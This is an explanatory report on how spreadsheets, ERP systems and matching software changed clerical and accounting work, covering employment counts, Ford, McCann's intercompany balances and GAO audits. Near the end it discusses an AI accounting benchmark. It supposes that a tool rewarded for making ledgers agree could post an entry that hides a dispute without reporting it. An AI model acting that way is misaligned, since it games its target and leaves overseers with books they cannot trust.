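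| Bookkeepers as a share of all workers | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Calculating-machine operators | 19,000 | 39,000 | 37,000 | 18,000 |
| Computer operators | 900 | 2,000 | 125,000 | 392,000 |

The number of bookkeepers rose by 68 per cent in the 1960s, when large companies were bringing in their first computers. In the 1970s it rose by only 10 per cent, while total employment rose by 28 per cent and the number of calculating-machine operators fell by half. Bookkeeping had begun to shrink as a share of employment before VisiCalc went on sale, so measuring the change only from 1980 would attribute to the spreadsheet a trend that was already under way.

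The Department of Labor's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, in the 2004–05 edition of its careers handbook, put the occupation at about 2 million jobs in 2002. The current edition, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), gives 1,532,400 for 2025 and projects a further fall by 2035. FRED's *Employed full time*, a narrower series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from BLS data, starts in 2000 and covers only clerks who work full time for an employer. The size of the loss, and even whether there was one, depends on which count is used.

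| Comparison | Change in the number of clerks |
|---|---|
| All clerks, 1980 to 2002 | +200,000 |
| All clerks, 1980 to 2025 | −270,000 |
| All clerks, 2002 to 2025 | −470,000 |
| Full-time employees only, 2000 to 2014 | −282,000 |
| Full-time employees only, 2000 to 2019 | −455,000 |
| Full-time employees only, 2000 to 2025 | −222,000 |
| Actual number in 2025 against the number needed to keep the 1980 share of employment | about −1.5 million |

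The figures in the first two rows come from a census, which counts people, and an employment handbook, which counts jobs, so a bookkeeper who works for two firms may appear twice in the later figure. The two sources may also define the occupation differently. The apparent rise of 200,000 between 1980 and 2002 is small enough that these differences could explain it. They are much less likely to hide a fall of 400,000 over the two decades when spreadsheets spread through American offices.

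The full-time series misses a large part of the occupation. It shows 1.07 million clerks in 2002, when the handbook counted about 2 million jobs. One clerk in four worked part time, which explains about half a million of the gap, and most of the rest were probably self-employed or held a second job. Comparing the 1980 census figure of 1.8 million with the 2014 full-time figure of 830,000 therefore gives a loss of almost a million, mostly because the full-time figure leaves people out.

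The size of the loss in this series depends a lot on the end year. The loss from 2000 to 2025 was half the loss from 2000 to 2019. Part of the recovery may be noise, because the series rises by 14 per cent between 2024 and 2025 alone, and Hunt and Hunt had warned that the household survey, which then covered about 60,000 households, was too small to give steady figures for single occupations.

The last row of the table adjusts for growth in total employment. In 1980 bookkeepers made up 1.8 per cent of the 98 million Americans at work. A little over 160 million Americans had jobs in 2025, so the occupation would have needed about 3 million people to keep its share, but it had half that. On this measure bookkeeping has declined more than the popular claim suggests.

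The 400,000 figure is therefore about right for the fall since 2002, but the date given for the loss is wrong. Most of the decline came in the 2000s and 2010s, more than twenty years after VisiCalc. The number of full-time clerks fell by 42 per cent between 2001 and 2019.

### Recounting the accountants

A Bloomberg analysis of BLS data, cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*, found 340,000 fewer accountants than five years earlier and 1.6 million remaining, which implies an earlier total of about 1.94 million. Constantz (2024), in *The U.S. is short 340,000 accountants*, dates the figure to March 2024, so the earlier total is for around 2019. Fortune (2022) reported that the number of working accountants and auditors fell 17 per cent from its 2019 peak to 2021, or by about 330,000 people. The two declines are nearly the same size, which suggests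 that almost all of the fall took place within two years.

The choice of end year affects the claim about accountants even more than the claim about clerks. The gain in accountants up to 2019 is 340,000 larger than the gain up to early 2024, whatever their number was in 1980. That difference is more than half of the 600,000 in the popular claim. A gain of 600,000 would require about 1.3 million accountants in 1980 if measured to 2019, but only 1 million if measured to 2024.

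The contrast between accountants and full-time bookkeeping clerks looks greatest if the comparison ends in 2019, when the number of accountants was at its peak and the number of full-time clerks was at its lowest in the series. By 2021 the number of accountants had fallen by a sixth, and the number of full-time clerks had risen from 657,000 to 741,000. Employers may have replaced some accountants with clerks. But the two occupations are similar, and the survey classifies people by how their household describes their work, so some of the change could be people who were classified differently from one year to the next.

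### What the counts leave out

Even exact counts would not show that the spreadsheet caused either change. The best argument that it helped accountants comes from Levy's users, who bought far more analysis once it became cheap. But the number of accountants could have grown for other reasons. The economy was much larger in 2019 than in 1980, and economic growth had produced most of the increase in clerical jobs in the 1970s. Congress rewrote the income tax in 1986, and in 2002 it required companies listed on the stock exchange to report on their internal controls, their procedures for preventing or catching errors and fraud. Both laws gave accountants work that would have existed without Excel.

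The evidence that spreadsheets cut clerks' jobs is weaker still. The clerks' main work was posting transactions to the ledger, which a spreadsheet does not do by itself. The Department of Labor blamed the occupation's stagnation in the early 2000s on office automation in general and on employers merging their record-keeping departments. It also noted that employers were increasingly hiring clerks through employment agencies. Specialised accounting software was making manual posting obsolete, and clerks typed in receipts and bills instead. The severe recession of 1981 and 1982 also struck just as the new office machines were spreading, and Hunt and Hunt could not separate the effects of the two.

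Changes in job titles affect the counts of both bookkeepers and accountants. When a company gives its bookkeeper the title of accountant, it moves one job from the shrinking occupation to the growing one. The Department of Labor also expected more demand for "full-charge" bookkeepers, who keep all of a company's books and do much of an accountant's work without the title. Stenographers' titles changed too. In the 1980s many people who typed up recorded dictation worked in word-processing centres, and their employers no longer called them stenographers, so stenographers were vanishing from the census while the amount of dictation probably rose.

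The counts don't show whether the clerks who lost their jobs became accountants. Clerks usually have no accounting degree, so few could have become accountants without years of study. Women held 88 per cent of the jobs in bookkeeping, payroll and billing in 1980. Researchers would have to follow individual clerks over time to find out what happened to them, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with telephone operators.

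The number of clerks fell from 2 million in 2002 to 1.53 million in 2025, but employers could have made that cut simply by not filling some vacancies. The fall averages about 20,000 a year, or 1 per cent of the occupation. Far more clerks than that leave or retire every year, and the Department of Labor expected most openings to come from replacing them. The counts therefore don't show that employers dismissed hundreds of thousands of clerks. If employers did shrink the occupation by leaving vacancies unfilled, the people who lost out were mostly those who would have become clerks and had to find other work, as happened to the young women who came of age after telephone companies automated their exchanges.

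Pay data would help settle some of this, as they did for the cotton pickers. If spreadsheets made accountants more valuable, their pay should have risen along with their numbers. If spreadsheets instead made accounting easier, more people could have entered the occupation while pay stood still or fell. The Rotterdam School of Management's *From ledgers to Lotus* (2026), published on 20 October, announced that the AI Economy Institute had made the school's researcher Caspar David Peter a fellow and would fund his project on what the spreadsheet did to accountants' pay. The project has only just been funded, so the effect on pay is still an open question.

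## What ERP systems changed in company accounting from the 1990s

After spreadsheets arrived, clerks still recorded deliveries and payments, and through the 1980s they did much of this work by passing documents between departments. In the 1990s, enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems took over a large part of this work. An ERP system links programs for purchasing, stock, sales, payroll and accounts through a shared database. SAP, Oracle, PeopleSoft and Baan sold well-known packages. *Implementing Enterprise Resource Planning Systems* (Caglio and Newman, 1999) cites an estimate that by 1997 more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had an ERP system or were installing one.

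### One purchase, on paper and in a shared database

*Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes how Ford paid its suppliers in the early 1980s. When the purchasing department ordered parts, it sent a copy of the order to accounts payable, the department that pays the bills. When the parts arrived, the receiving staff sent accounts payable a second document, and the supplier sent an invoice. A clerk compared 14 items of data across the three documents and paid if they matched. The department spent most of its time on orders where they didn't match, because a clerk had to hold back the payment and find out why.

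In an ERP system, the three papers become three entries in one database. Suppose a factory orders 100 motors at $40 each, and the supplier delivers 95 but bills for all 100. The table shows what happens in a typical set-up.

| Event | Who enters it | What the system posts to the general ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Order for 100 motors | Buyer | Nothing, because the factory owes nothing yet |
| 95 motors arrive | Receiving clerk | $3,800 added to stock, and $3,800 to a holding account for goods not yet billed |
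| Invoice for $4,000 | Accounts clerk, or the supplier electronically | $4,000 added to the supplier's account and taken off the holding account |
| Payment | Nobody, if the first three entries agree | $4,000 taken off the supplier's account and the bank balance |

The holding account contains only $3,800, so the invoice leaves a difference of $200. The system blocks the payment and adds the invoice to a clerk's list of problems. If the other five motors are on their way, their arrival will clear the difference. If they aren't, the clerk has to ask the supplier for a credit note.

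If all 100 motors had arrived, an electronic invoice could have been processed without anyone in accounts handling it. Nobody would have copied the order, filed or compared the papers, or typed the same purchase into a stock record, a supplier's account and the ledger. The receiving clerk's entry is now also an accounting entry, so part of the bookkeeping now happens at the loading dock. The clerks who remain in accounts payable mostly deal with purchases that have gone wrong.

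Ford built its own database before ERP packages were common, and it asked suppliers to stop sending invoices. The computer compared the part number, unit of measure and supplier code on the order and the receipt, then prepared the cheque. Accounts payable had employed more than 500 people in North America. Ford's managers had planned to cut about a fifth of them by speeding up the old process, until they learned that Mazda did the work with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford's department looked five times too big. Hammer reports that headcount fell by 75 per cent where Ford introduced the new process.

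That figure deserves some caution. Hammer was a consultant who advised companies to redesign their work in this way. According to the business magazine strategy+business, the consultancy Index, which worked closely with him, collected such stories as the foundation of a new line of business. The magazine leaves out Hammer's qualification and says Ford cut three-quarters of the whole staff. Neither account gives the number of clerks who lost their jobs rather than moved to other work at Ford. The saving also came partly from a new rule to pay when the goods arrived instead of when the invoice did, so a company that bought the software but kept its old rules would probably have saved less.

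### The work that the system added

Before an ERP system can post transactions, people have to design the chart of accounts, the numbered list of every account in the ledger. A group with factories in six countries, for example, has to choose whether transport costs go into one account or six, and then get all the factories to use the same list. *ERP systems and management accounting* (2012), which draws on interviews with the controllers (heads of internal accounting) of 13 major Canadian firms, links ERP systems to standardised transaction processing and a longer chart of accounts.

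Someone also has to maintain the master data, the standing records that every transaction draws on, such as suppliers' bank details, part numbers and agreed prices. If the motor's price rises to $40 and the record still gives $38, every delivery will produce a mismatch until somebody corrects the record. The company also has to decide who may do what in the system, and update these access rights whenever people change jobs, because an employee who can both add a supplier and approve payments could invent a supplier and pay themselves. Auditors later test whether the company has kept access rights under control.

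Some of these choices are hard to undo. Granlund (2009), in *On the Interface Between Accounting and Modern Information Technology*, describes a company that had to accept SAP's method of valuing stock, a moving average of purchase prices, although it wanted to use others. Early choices can also prevent a group from setting prices between its own companies as it would like. Adding a subsidiary later takes work by IT staff and consultants. Thomas Davenport warned in *Harvard Business Review* (1998) that these systems push a company towards generic processes even where its own way of working gives it an advantage.

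Work on the system therefore continues after it is first installed. Granlund notes that each new version is a laborious and costly project, and that accountants often become the "main users" who maintain the system and train others. He suggests that system work may take up more than half of some finance professionals' time, though he admits that much of the evidence is anecdotal. One controller concluded that "it all comes down to software" after spending his first two years in the post buying, installing, altering and connecting accounting software.

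A case from Italy shows what can happen when nobody updates the costs used in an ERP system. Chiucchi, Gatti and Marasca (2012), in *The relationship between management accounting systems and ERP systems*, studied Tulip, a medium-sized manufacturer that installed SAP in 2005, using 16 interviews totalling 39 hours and 47 company documents. Along with SAP, Tulip adopted standard costs, which are advance estimates of what each product should cost. Each month the controller reported profits within a week using standard costs, and the chief financial officer reported them again about ten days later using actual costs. The controller's figure was always higher, and the gap grew for two years because nobody had updated the standards. The controller knew the reason, but the general manager thought the gap was a matter of presentation, and others in the company regarded SAP's figures as "certified".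 The software had removed the routine checking of data, and people had stopped doubting the results.

New tasks of this kind are an example of the reinstatement effect, but few of them suit the clerks who used to match invoices. *The ERP system impact on the role of accountants* (Chen, Yan Huang and colleagues, 2012), which uses data mainly from Shanghai, Beijing and Taiwan, concludes that accountants need to understand financial accounting, IT and management once a system is in place. The study covers only the short term. Consultants and IT staff, who aren't counted as accountants, do much of the other new work.

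### Moving the accounts department

Clerks had to work near paper orders and invoices to compare them. With a shared database, a clerk in Kraków can resolve a problem with an invoice for a factory in Coventry. Many groups therefore closed their subsidiaries' accounts departments and moved the work to a shared service centre, an office that keeps the books for several companies in the group. Granlund reports that some people call this internal outsourcing, that its main aim is to cut administrative costs, and that integrated systems are said to be one of its main causes. A much smaller staff could then prepare reports for the whole company, instead of every subsidiary having its own people for each kind of report.

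The number of jobs lost depends on whether one counts them at the subsidiaries or across the whole group. In an invented example, a group has 12 subsidiaries with five accounts payable clerks each, or 60 in total. Automatic matching halves the work, leaving enough for 30 people. The group moves that work to one centre, where 25 people can manage it because they cover for each other's holidays and busy weeks. The subsidiaries have then lost 60 jobs, while the group as a whole has lost 35.

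- The 12 sites lose all 60 jobs.
- If the centre is in the same country, the country loses 35.
- If the centre is abroad, the country loses 60, although the software removed only 30 and pooling the work removed five.

If an outside contractor runs the centre instead, the group's own headcount also falls by 60, but 25 people are still doing the work elsewhere. A study that counted staff at one site before and after would attribute all five job losses there to the software, which caused only half of them.

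Caglio and Newman found that large companies in 1998 were shrinking their management accounting departments, setting up shared centres and outsourcing some activities, often while installing an integrated system. Their project comprised four case studies and a survey of firms linked to an Italian business school. They attribute the reduced need for people in the most standardised work to the shared centres and the outsourcing. Their findings were preliminary, and they give no numbers. Firms that meant to cut costs anyway may have bought the software as part of the same plan, in which case it made the cuts easier but was not the reason for them.

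### What management accountants did with the time

Researchers have studied management accountants much more than clerks. Management accountants prepare figures for a company's own managers, such as budgets, product costs and monthly results. Optimists expected ERP systems to produce the routine reports and leave the accountants free to advise.

Granlund and Teemu Malmi published the best-known early test in 2002, a field study of ten companies in Finland. They found only small changes in management accountants' techniques. Companies kept the same kinds of budgets and costings and ran them on new software. Routine tasks had become more automated, which Granlund expected to leave more time for analysis in the long run, and in some cases the number of staff, including accountants, had fallen. Many of the companies were still installing their systems or had little experience with them, so Granlund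 and Malmi asked in their title whether the moderate impact was a lag or a permanent outcome.

Scapens and Jazayeri (2003), in *ERP systems and management accounting change*, followed the introduction of SAP over time in the European division of an American multinational, because they thought a single round of visits was the wrong way to study its effects. They too found no fundamental change in the accounting information itself. But the company had eliminated routine jobs, line managers looked up results themselves instead of waiting for a report, and management accountants helped them understand and use the figures. They argue that SAP opened opportunities for changes that were already under way, and don't claim that it drove all of them.

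Sangster, Leech and Grabski, in *ERP implementations and their impact upon management accountants*, tried to find out how general the pattern was. They sent questionnaires to management accountants in large British organisations. Of the 668 who received one, 92 replied, and 62 of those worked in organisations with an ERP system. Respondents who rated their system a success also tended to report a better role and less time spent collecting data, though the result for data collection was weak. Where the system had failed, accountants kept their old tasks and had extra work to make up for its shortcomings. Almost a fifth of respondents considered their company's system a failure.

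The survey supports the optimistic reading less strongly than its conclusion suggests. The same people judged both the system and its effect on their work, so someone who liked their new role may have rated the software more generously. A third of the organisations hadn't installed the finance modules. The change in time spent on data analysis averaged 4.67 on a scale where 4 should mean no change and 7 a large increase. Sangster and colleagues describe this as a slight decrease, but on their scale it is a slight increase. The change had no significant link with how successful the system was.

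When an ERP system frees accountants' time, they do more analysis only if their employer wants it. At Tulip, the controller no longer had to check data, and the company had him spend the spare hours on book entries and invoice control. Two years after the installation, he had moved from the general manager's staff to the finance department, whose head regarded him as an administrative employee who also did some controlling.

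Budgeting often stayed in spreadsheets, where it had been since the 1980s. Senior managers at a Finnish paper mill told Granlund and Malmi that all budgeting took place in the ERP system, but the mill's controllers said they made the budgets in a spreadsheet and pasted them into the ERP system for distribution. *Accounting Solutions Use for Budgeting in ERP* examines budgets, forecasts and the comparison of plans with results at five companies. All five used Excel or other separate tools because the accounting software didn't do what users wanted.

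Centralisation gave local accountants another reason to keep their spreadsheets. In many large companies, headquarters controls which reports are available. An accountant who needs a new one has to apply for it, and has to build it alone unless enough colleagues ask for something similar. Drum, Pernsteiner and Revak (2017), in *Workarounds in an SAP environment*, found that such workarounds made an organisation's financial information less complete, neutral and accurate.

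Later evidence doesn't settle whether the effects seen in 2002 were small only because change takes time. If so, firms that had used their systems longest should report the most change. But *Drivers of change in management accounting practices in an ERP environment*, a survey of 70 firms, found that late adopters reported greater change. Later versions of the software may have changed more, or people at late-adopting firms may have remembered the old methods better. *The Intertwined Functions of Advanced Information Systems and Management Control Practice* (Bredmar and Melin, 2021) reports that finance staff in 97 Swedish municipalities considered integrated systems important to their work, though more than a third thought the systems could be more useful.

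ERP systems took over much of the recording and routine reporting, but accountants kept using spreadsheets for planning and one-off questions, which need figures that no transaction has yet produced. How much accountants moved into advising managers varied from firm to firm, and the move usually happened where the firm had chosen it. Some analysis also left the accounting department. Niels Dechow and Jan Mouritsen have argued that studies of accountants' techniques miss the larger effect, because managers in other departments now do part of the work of management control. The first spreadsheets had also shifted work from specialists to managers.

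### How many jobs went

Few of these researchers counted staff. In the British survey, 34 people answered a question on whether the number of management accountants had changed. Eighteen reported no change, ten a reduction of 5 to 35 per cent, and six an increase of 5 to 100 per cent. The net effect can't be calculated without knowing the size of each department, since a rise of 100 per cent may mean that one accountant became two. Earlier case studies by the same researchers in seven British organisations found that some management accountants without the new skills lost their jobs or left.

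Clerks appear in the record even less often. At Tulip, the number of administrative employees fell by about a quarter after the installation. Scapens and Jazayeri, as quoted by Bredmar and Melin, reported "a reduction in the size of the accounting function" at the multinational they followed. Neither study followed the people who left. Company interviews also reach only current employees, so the accountants who describe more interesting work are the ones who kept their jobs.

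Company-wide statistics are larger in scale but provide little information about accounting. Poston and Grabski (2001), in *Financial impacts of enterprise resource planning implementations*, found that the number of employees per dollar of revenue fell in each of the three years after a company adopted an ERP system. This figure covers all employees, including factory workers, although Chiucchi and colleagues cite it as evidence that accounting departments shrink. Selling and administrative costs, which normally include the pay of accounts staff, did not fall significantly as a share of revenue.

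Poston and Grabski's *The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning Systems on Firm Performance* compared adopters with similar companies that had no system and found that the companies without one reduced their employees by more, which further weakens the link between ERP adoption and job cuts. That comparison covers only the year after adoption, when a new system may still be causing disruption. In a retail chain studied in *Firm and Employee Effects of an Enterprise Information System* (2011), sales and stock turnover dropped by 7 per cent at first and took 6 to 12 months to recover, while employees' work intensified.

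National counts don't show how much of the fall in the number of American bookkeeping clerks after 2001 came from ERP systems. The fall is consistent with the spread of these systems, but service centres abroad and cheaper accounting packages for small firms were spreading in the same years.

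## Why intercompany reconciliation outlived the systems meant to remove it

An ERP system can match an order, a delivery and a bill because one company holds all three records. In an intercompany transaction, such as a sale, loan or charge between two companies in the same group, each company records the deal in its own ledger, often in a different system and currency. Intercompany reconciliation is the work of making the two records agree. Software has taken over much of the arithmetic, but people still do a good deal of the reconciling.

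### Why a group removes its internal dealings

Accounting rules treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one business. Otherwise, the parent could raise its reported revenue by selling goods to its own subsidiaries. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), or IFRS 10, applies in most countries outside the United States. It requires a parent to add its subsidiaries' accounts to its own, line by line, and then remove in full whatever the companies owe, sell or pay to each other. Accountants call these two steps consolidation and elimination. The American rule, ASC 810, is similar. According to a teaching page from the University of North Dakota, it treats the group as a single economic entity, so any profit on goods still inside the group must be removed.

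Suppose a parent's ledger shows that a subsidiary owes it $100,000, made up of $97,000 for goods and $3,000 for freight, which the parent passed on at cost. The subsidiary's ledger shows a debt of $92,000 because the subsidiary has not posted the freight bill and has deducted $5,000 for goods it returned. The parent has not recorded the return.

| | Parent's ledger: owed by subsidiary | Subsidiary's ledger: owed to parent |
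|---|---|---|
| Balance before reconciliation | $100,000 | $92,000 |
| Freight the subsidiary had not posted | | +$3,000 |
| Return the parent had not recorded | −$5,000 | |
| Agreed balance | $95,000 | $95,000 |

An accountant has to find both causes of the mismatch, confirm that the goods came back, and correct each ledger. The group can then cancel the $95,000 one company is owed against the $95,000 the other owes.

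The group's accounts must also leave out the internal sale. After the return, the parent has sold $92,000 of goods to the subsidiary. At a 25 per cent margin, the goods cost the parent $69,000 and its profit was $23,000. The subsidiary still has a quarter of the goods in stock, so the group has not yet earned a quarter of that profit, $5,750. Suppose the subsidiary sold the other three-quarters to outside customers for $90,000.

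| | Parent | Subsidiary | Removed | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $92,000 | $90,000 | −$92,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost of goods sold | $69,000 | $69,000 | −$86,250 | $51,750 |
| Profit before freight | $23,000 | $21,000 | −$5,750 | $38,250 |
| Unsold stock | none | $23,000 | −$5,750 | $17,250 |

The group's figures now match what a single company would have reported if it had made and sold the goods. The parent charged the freight at cost, so there is no profit on it to remove.

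Some accounting programs cancel balances between group companies automatically. Sage Intacct's documentation, *Inter-entity auto-eliminations in Consolidation*, describes how its program does this during consolidation for the accounts that the user has listed. But if nobody had corrected the two ledgers, cancelling $92,000 from each side would leave $8,000 that the group appears to owe itself.

A hurried accountant can remove the difference with a balancing entry, known as a plug, that writes off the $8,000 as a cost. This would be roughly right for the freight, because the parent did pay a carrier $3,000. But the returned goods, which cost $3,750 to make, are back in the parent's warehouse, and the plug would write them off as if they were lost.

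### Where the differences come from

When a parent posts a freight charge on 30 December and its subsidiary posts it on 4 January, their ledgers disagree at the year end although neither contains a mistake. Some groups also have subsidiaries whose financial year ends on a different date. If a common date is impracticable, IFRS 10 lets a parent use a subsidiary's accounts dated up to three months before or after its own, but the parent must adjust for significant transactions in between.

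Changes in exchange rates can make two records that started out equal stop matching. Suppose a British subsidiary owes its American parent $10,000 and records the debt as £8,000, at $1.25 to the pound. By the year end the pound is worth $1.30. If nobody updates the subsidiary's record, the group converts the £8,000 to $10,400. Under the American rule quoted in Deloitte's *6.3 Intra-Entity Profit*, the group removes the profit in unsold stock at the exchange rate on the date of the sale, or at a reasonable average, rather than at the year-end rate.

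Two companies that share an ERP system can set it up so that recording a sale in one company's ledger also records the purchase in the other's. Companies with separate systems may give the same product, customer or invoice different numbers, so a program can't easily tell that two entries belong together. A group that buys another company usually inherits its system, account list and accounting habits.

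Tax rules add another kind of difference. A transfer price is what one group company charges another, and tax authorities expect it to be close to what unrelated companies would pay. Groups often set a target margin for a subsidiary and correct the price at the end of the year. If a subsidiary with $10 million of sales was meant to earn 4 per cent and earned 6 per cent, the parent may send it an extra bill for $200,000. That bill covers a whole year of deliveries and does not match any single invoice. It also raises the cost of goods the subsidiary has not yet sold, so someone has to recalculate how much of the parent's profit is included in the value of that stock.

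Finally, the two companies may disagree about whether the money is due. A charge for shared marketing or management time comes with no delivery note, so there may be no document to settle the argument.

The number of company pairs to check for these differences grows much faster than the group. Among *n* companies there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so a group of 50 has 1,225 and a group of 200 has 19,900. Buying ten more companies would add 545 pairs to the group of 50. Most pairs in a real group rarely or never trade. A group can also reduce the number by routing all dealings through one central company, which would leave the group of 200 with 199 pairs.

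### McCann's unreconciled accounts, 1997 to 2002

Intercompany differences build up when managers have a reason to leave them alone, as they did at the advertising agency McCann Erickson. McCann was the largest subsidiary of the Interpublic Group, which corrected its published results for 1997 to 2002 by $181 million. About $101 million of that came from intercompany charges that McCann should have recorded as expenses. This account comes from the SEC's *Complaint* (2008), which sets out the US securities regulator's allegations against two McCann executives.

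McCann's region for Europe, the Middle East and Africa had 193 agencies in 40 countries, which made 18,528 possible pairs. McCann as a whole bought more than 100 companies between 1996 and 2001. When one agency coordinated work for a global client, it charged part of the cost to the others that benefited. Some of those agencies disputed the bills and put the amount in a holding account marked "in dispute" or "in transit" instead of recording an expense. These holding accounts were often separate from the accounts meant for intercompany balances, so an automatic elimination that covers only the intercompany accounts would miss such entries.

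Interpublic already had a rule that would have prevented much of this. An agency had to record every intercompany invoice in the month it arrived, even if it disputed the bill, and headquarters would settle disputes that the agencies could not. By June 1998 McCann's records were out of balance by $40 million. In 1999 the auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers, found unsettled invoices dating back to 1989.

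According to the SEC, managers put off reconciliation because it would turn disputed balances into losses and make them miss profit targets. In November 1999 the region's operating chief moved a reconciliation meeting to January because he expected write-offs that the company would rather take the following year. Seven months later the region's new finance director complained that his headquarters still didn't have any intercompany schedules from some offices. The operating chief replied that "we have been dancing around this subject for years."

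In April 2002, after six years of failed reminders, Interpublic's audit committee ordered every subsidiary to reconcile by 30 September. McCann's new controller then told agencies that any still out of balance on 10 June would be charged 10 per cent of the difference, and that the charge would affect bonuses. The deadline and penalty produced the full correction, which Interpublic had announced by November. The complaint gives only the regulator's side, but it quotes many emails and audit memoranda written at the time.

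### Dealings between US government agencies

US federal departments buy services from each other and must remove those dealings from the government's combined accounts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits these accounts, has declined to give an opinion on the main statements for every fiscal year from 1997 to 2025. One of the three major obstacles it names is the government's inability to account properly for dealings between its agencies.

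GAO's *Independent Auditor's Report* for 2025 describes considerable progress. The Treasury sends agencies a quarterly scorecard of their differences and meets with the agencies to resolve them. In 2024 and 2025 this reduced the differences to amounts the Treasury considered immaterial. The Treasury then removed the remainder by adjusting the government's net cost, in effect a small, disclosed plug.

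The weakness remains because the Treasury compares summary balances, and two totals can agree even when the entries behind them do not. In the earlier example, if the subsidiary had also overstated another bill by $8,000, it would have shown $100,000, the same as its parent. Several agencies still could not identify all their transactions with other agencies or fully reconcile them. The Department of Defense could not reliably record which agency was on the other side of each transaction.

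The GAO treats 38 entities as significant for its audit, and these make only 703 possible pairs. The number of pairs therefore can't be the main difficulty, although a department the size of Defense also has many internal dealings. The missing information about trading partners is a record-keeping failure that faster comparison wouldn't fix.

### How matching software works

Several kinds of program now compare intercompany records. The Journal of Accountancy recommends separate matching software because reconciliation can take a lot of an accounting department's time. The software loads the unsettled items from both ledgers and tries to pair them.

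The simplest method pairs two entries only if they share an exact identifier, such as an invoice number. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) uses this method for broadband billing because it avoids false matches and lets auditors see why each pair was made. The method fails when systems write identifiers differently. Most of the failures the paper describes happen because systems update at different times, as when one records a new connection on Tuesday and the billing system records it on Thursday.

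Other programs score how similar two entries are, using the amount, date, company name and description, and accept pairs above a chosen score. *On the problem of entity matching and its application in automated settlement* (2022) applies this approach to customers' payments. The goal is to find as many true pairs as possible while keeping at least 99 per cent of the accepted pairs correct.

Suppose two ledgers contain 10,000 true pairs and the matching program accepts 8,000 pairs. At 99 per cent precision, 7,920 of these are right and 80 are wrong. Staff must find the other 2,080 true pairs, and they may never look at the 80 false ones. Lowering the program's threshold for accepting a match would leave them fewer pairs to find but more false matches to undo.

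In the example of the parent and subsidiary, a program could do nearly all the comparing by matching all $97,000 of goods, leaving only the freight and the return. Someone would still have to find out whether the warehouse had received the returned goods and whether the parent accepted them. Paying the agreed balance can also take work. Deloitte describes intercompany staff working out by hand which balances the companies can offset against each other, because the balances are in several systems and approvals are sent by email or similar messages.

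### What newer AI tools add

Software suppliers now offer AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out several steps of a task. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) catalogues 200 such agents, including one that matches intercompany invoices, finds discrepancies between the two companies and proposes fixes. According to its entry, the agent eliminates manual reconciliation, but the entry is a product description and no measured result supports the claim.

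Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, tested six language models on a related job. They gave the models 710 bundles of synthetic invoices, bank statements, contracts and other papers, each bundle for one business, and asked for the bookkeeping entries and a balance sheet. They planted a contradiction in 230 of the bundles, and the models were supposed to report it instead of producing a balance sheet. Practising finance professionals checked a sample, and a certified accountant reviewed a further 143 bundles and rejected none.

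The best model produced an exactly correct balance sheet for 46 per cent of the sound bundles. Models often chose the right account and amount but cited the wrong documents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this in 52 per cent of its otherwise correct entries in a smaller test set. Such an entry would be a poor basis for settling a dispute between two companies, because the subsidiary's accountant would open the cited document and find a different transaction.

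Tumpati and colleagues also showed models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries and let them try once more. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three families of models, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying the planted contradictions. A tool rewarded for making two ledgers agree could similarly propose an entry that removes the difference without reporting the dispute behind it.

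These scores are a poor guide to what AI could do at the end of 2026. The test included small models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, so the strongest current models would very probably do better. The test also used one company's papers at a time, so it did not measure intercompany reconciliation.

Better models could take over much of the investigation, such as finding the carrier's bill or the warehouse record. They would not remove the conflict of interest at McCann, where an agency that accepted a charge lowered its own profit. A group could let software post disputed bills automatically under a rule like Interpublic's, but its managers would have to agree to be bound by it.

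### Hours, errors and restatements

There is little good public evidence on the labour involved. APQC, a benchmarking organisation, measures the share of intercompany transactions that companies process entirely by hand (*Percentage of intercompany transactions processed using a fully manual method*), but only its members can see the figures. Most other figures come from firms that sell software or advice on the subject.

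| Survey | Who ran it | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourQ, 2021 | Software vendor | 55% wanted central handling of disputes, and 50% wanted automation of manual work | FourQ sells both |
| Deloitte, 2022 | Consultancy | 40.6% expected their organisation to spend more time and effort on intercompany accounting | Audience of a webcast on the subject |
| Hackett Group, 2023 | Consultancy | Highly automated companies had 75% fewer staff on the process | Its own clients, with no sample size given |
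| BlackLine, 2023 | Software vendor | 99% of more than 260 respondents reported difficulties | BlackLine sells a remedy |

CPA Practice Advisor (2021) reported the FourQ survey and an executive's claim that ERP systems can rarely manage large companies' intercompany work. E3 Magazine's *BlackLine study* (2023) reported the other vendor's results. A finding that 99 per cent of people have some difficulty with their work is weak evidence of how many hours the work takes.

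*Intercompany Accounting to Get More Support From Many in Year Ahead* (Deloitte, 2022) reports a poll of more than 3,900 people, not all of whom answered every question. About a third worked for organisations that operated in only one country. Asked for the greatest challenge, 24.4 per cent chose technology, including separate systems, and 22.5 per cent chose scattered or incomplete data. Mergers came next at 10.8 per cent. In an earlier poll (Deloitte, 2016), only 9.2 per cent had a thorough, well-communicated framework. In 2022, 63.7 per cent had some kind of intercompany programme, but the two questions differ too much to measure progress.

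*Intercompany Accounting Done Right Saves Time, Money, Effort and Reduces Risk* (Ferguson, 2023) reports the results of the Hackett survey. Companies that named their main problems put unconnected ERP systems first, followed by timing differences. The 75 per cent gap in staff does not show what automation would save at any one company, because groups with fewer subsidiaries or a single ERP system would be easier to automate and would need fewer people anyway.

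Ferguson also estimates that a company with $10 billion in revenue and a badly run process could save $1 million to $2 million a year. If all of the savings came from pay, at $100,000 a person, they would equal only 10 to 20 jobs. Replacing several ERP systems usually costs far more, so a company may reasonably decide to keep the staff. Ferguson adds that the people who run the process often lack the authority to make other departments follow the rules.

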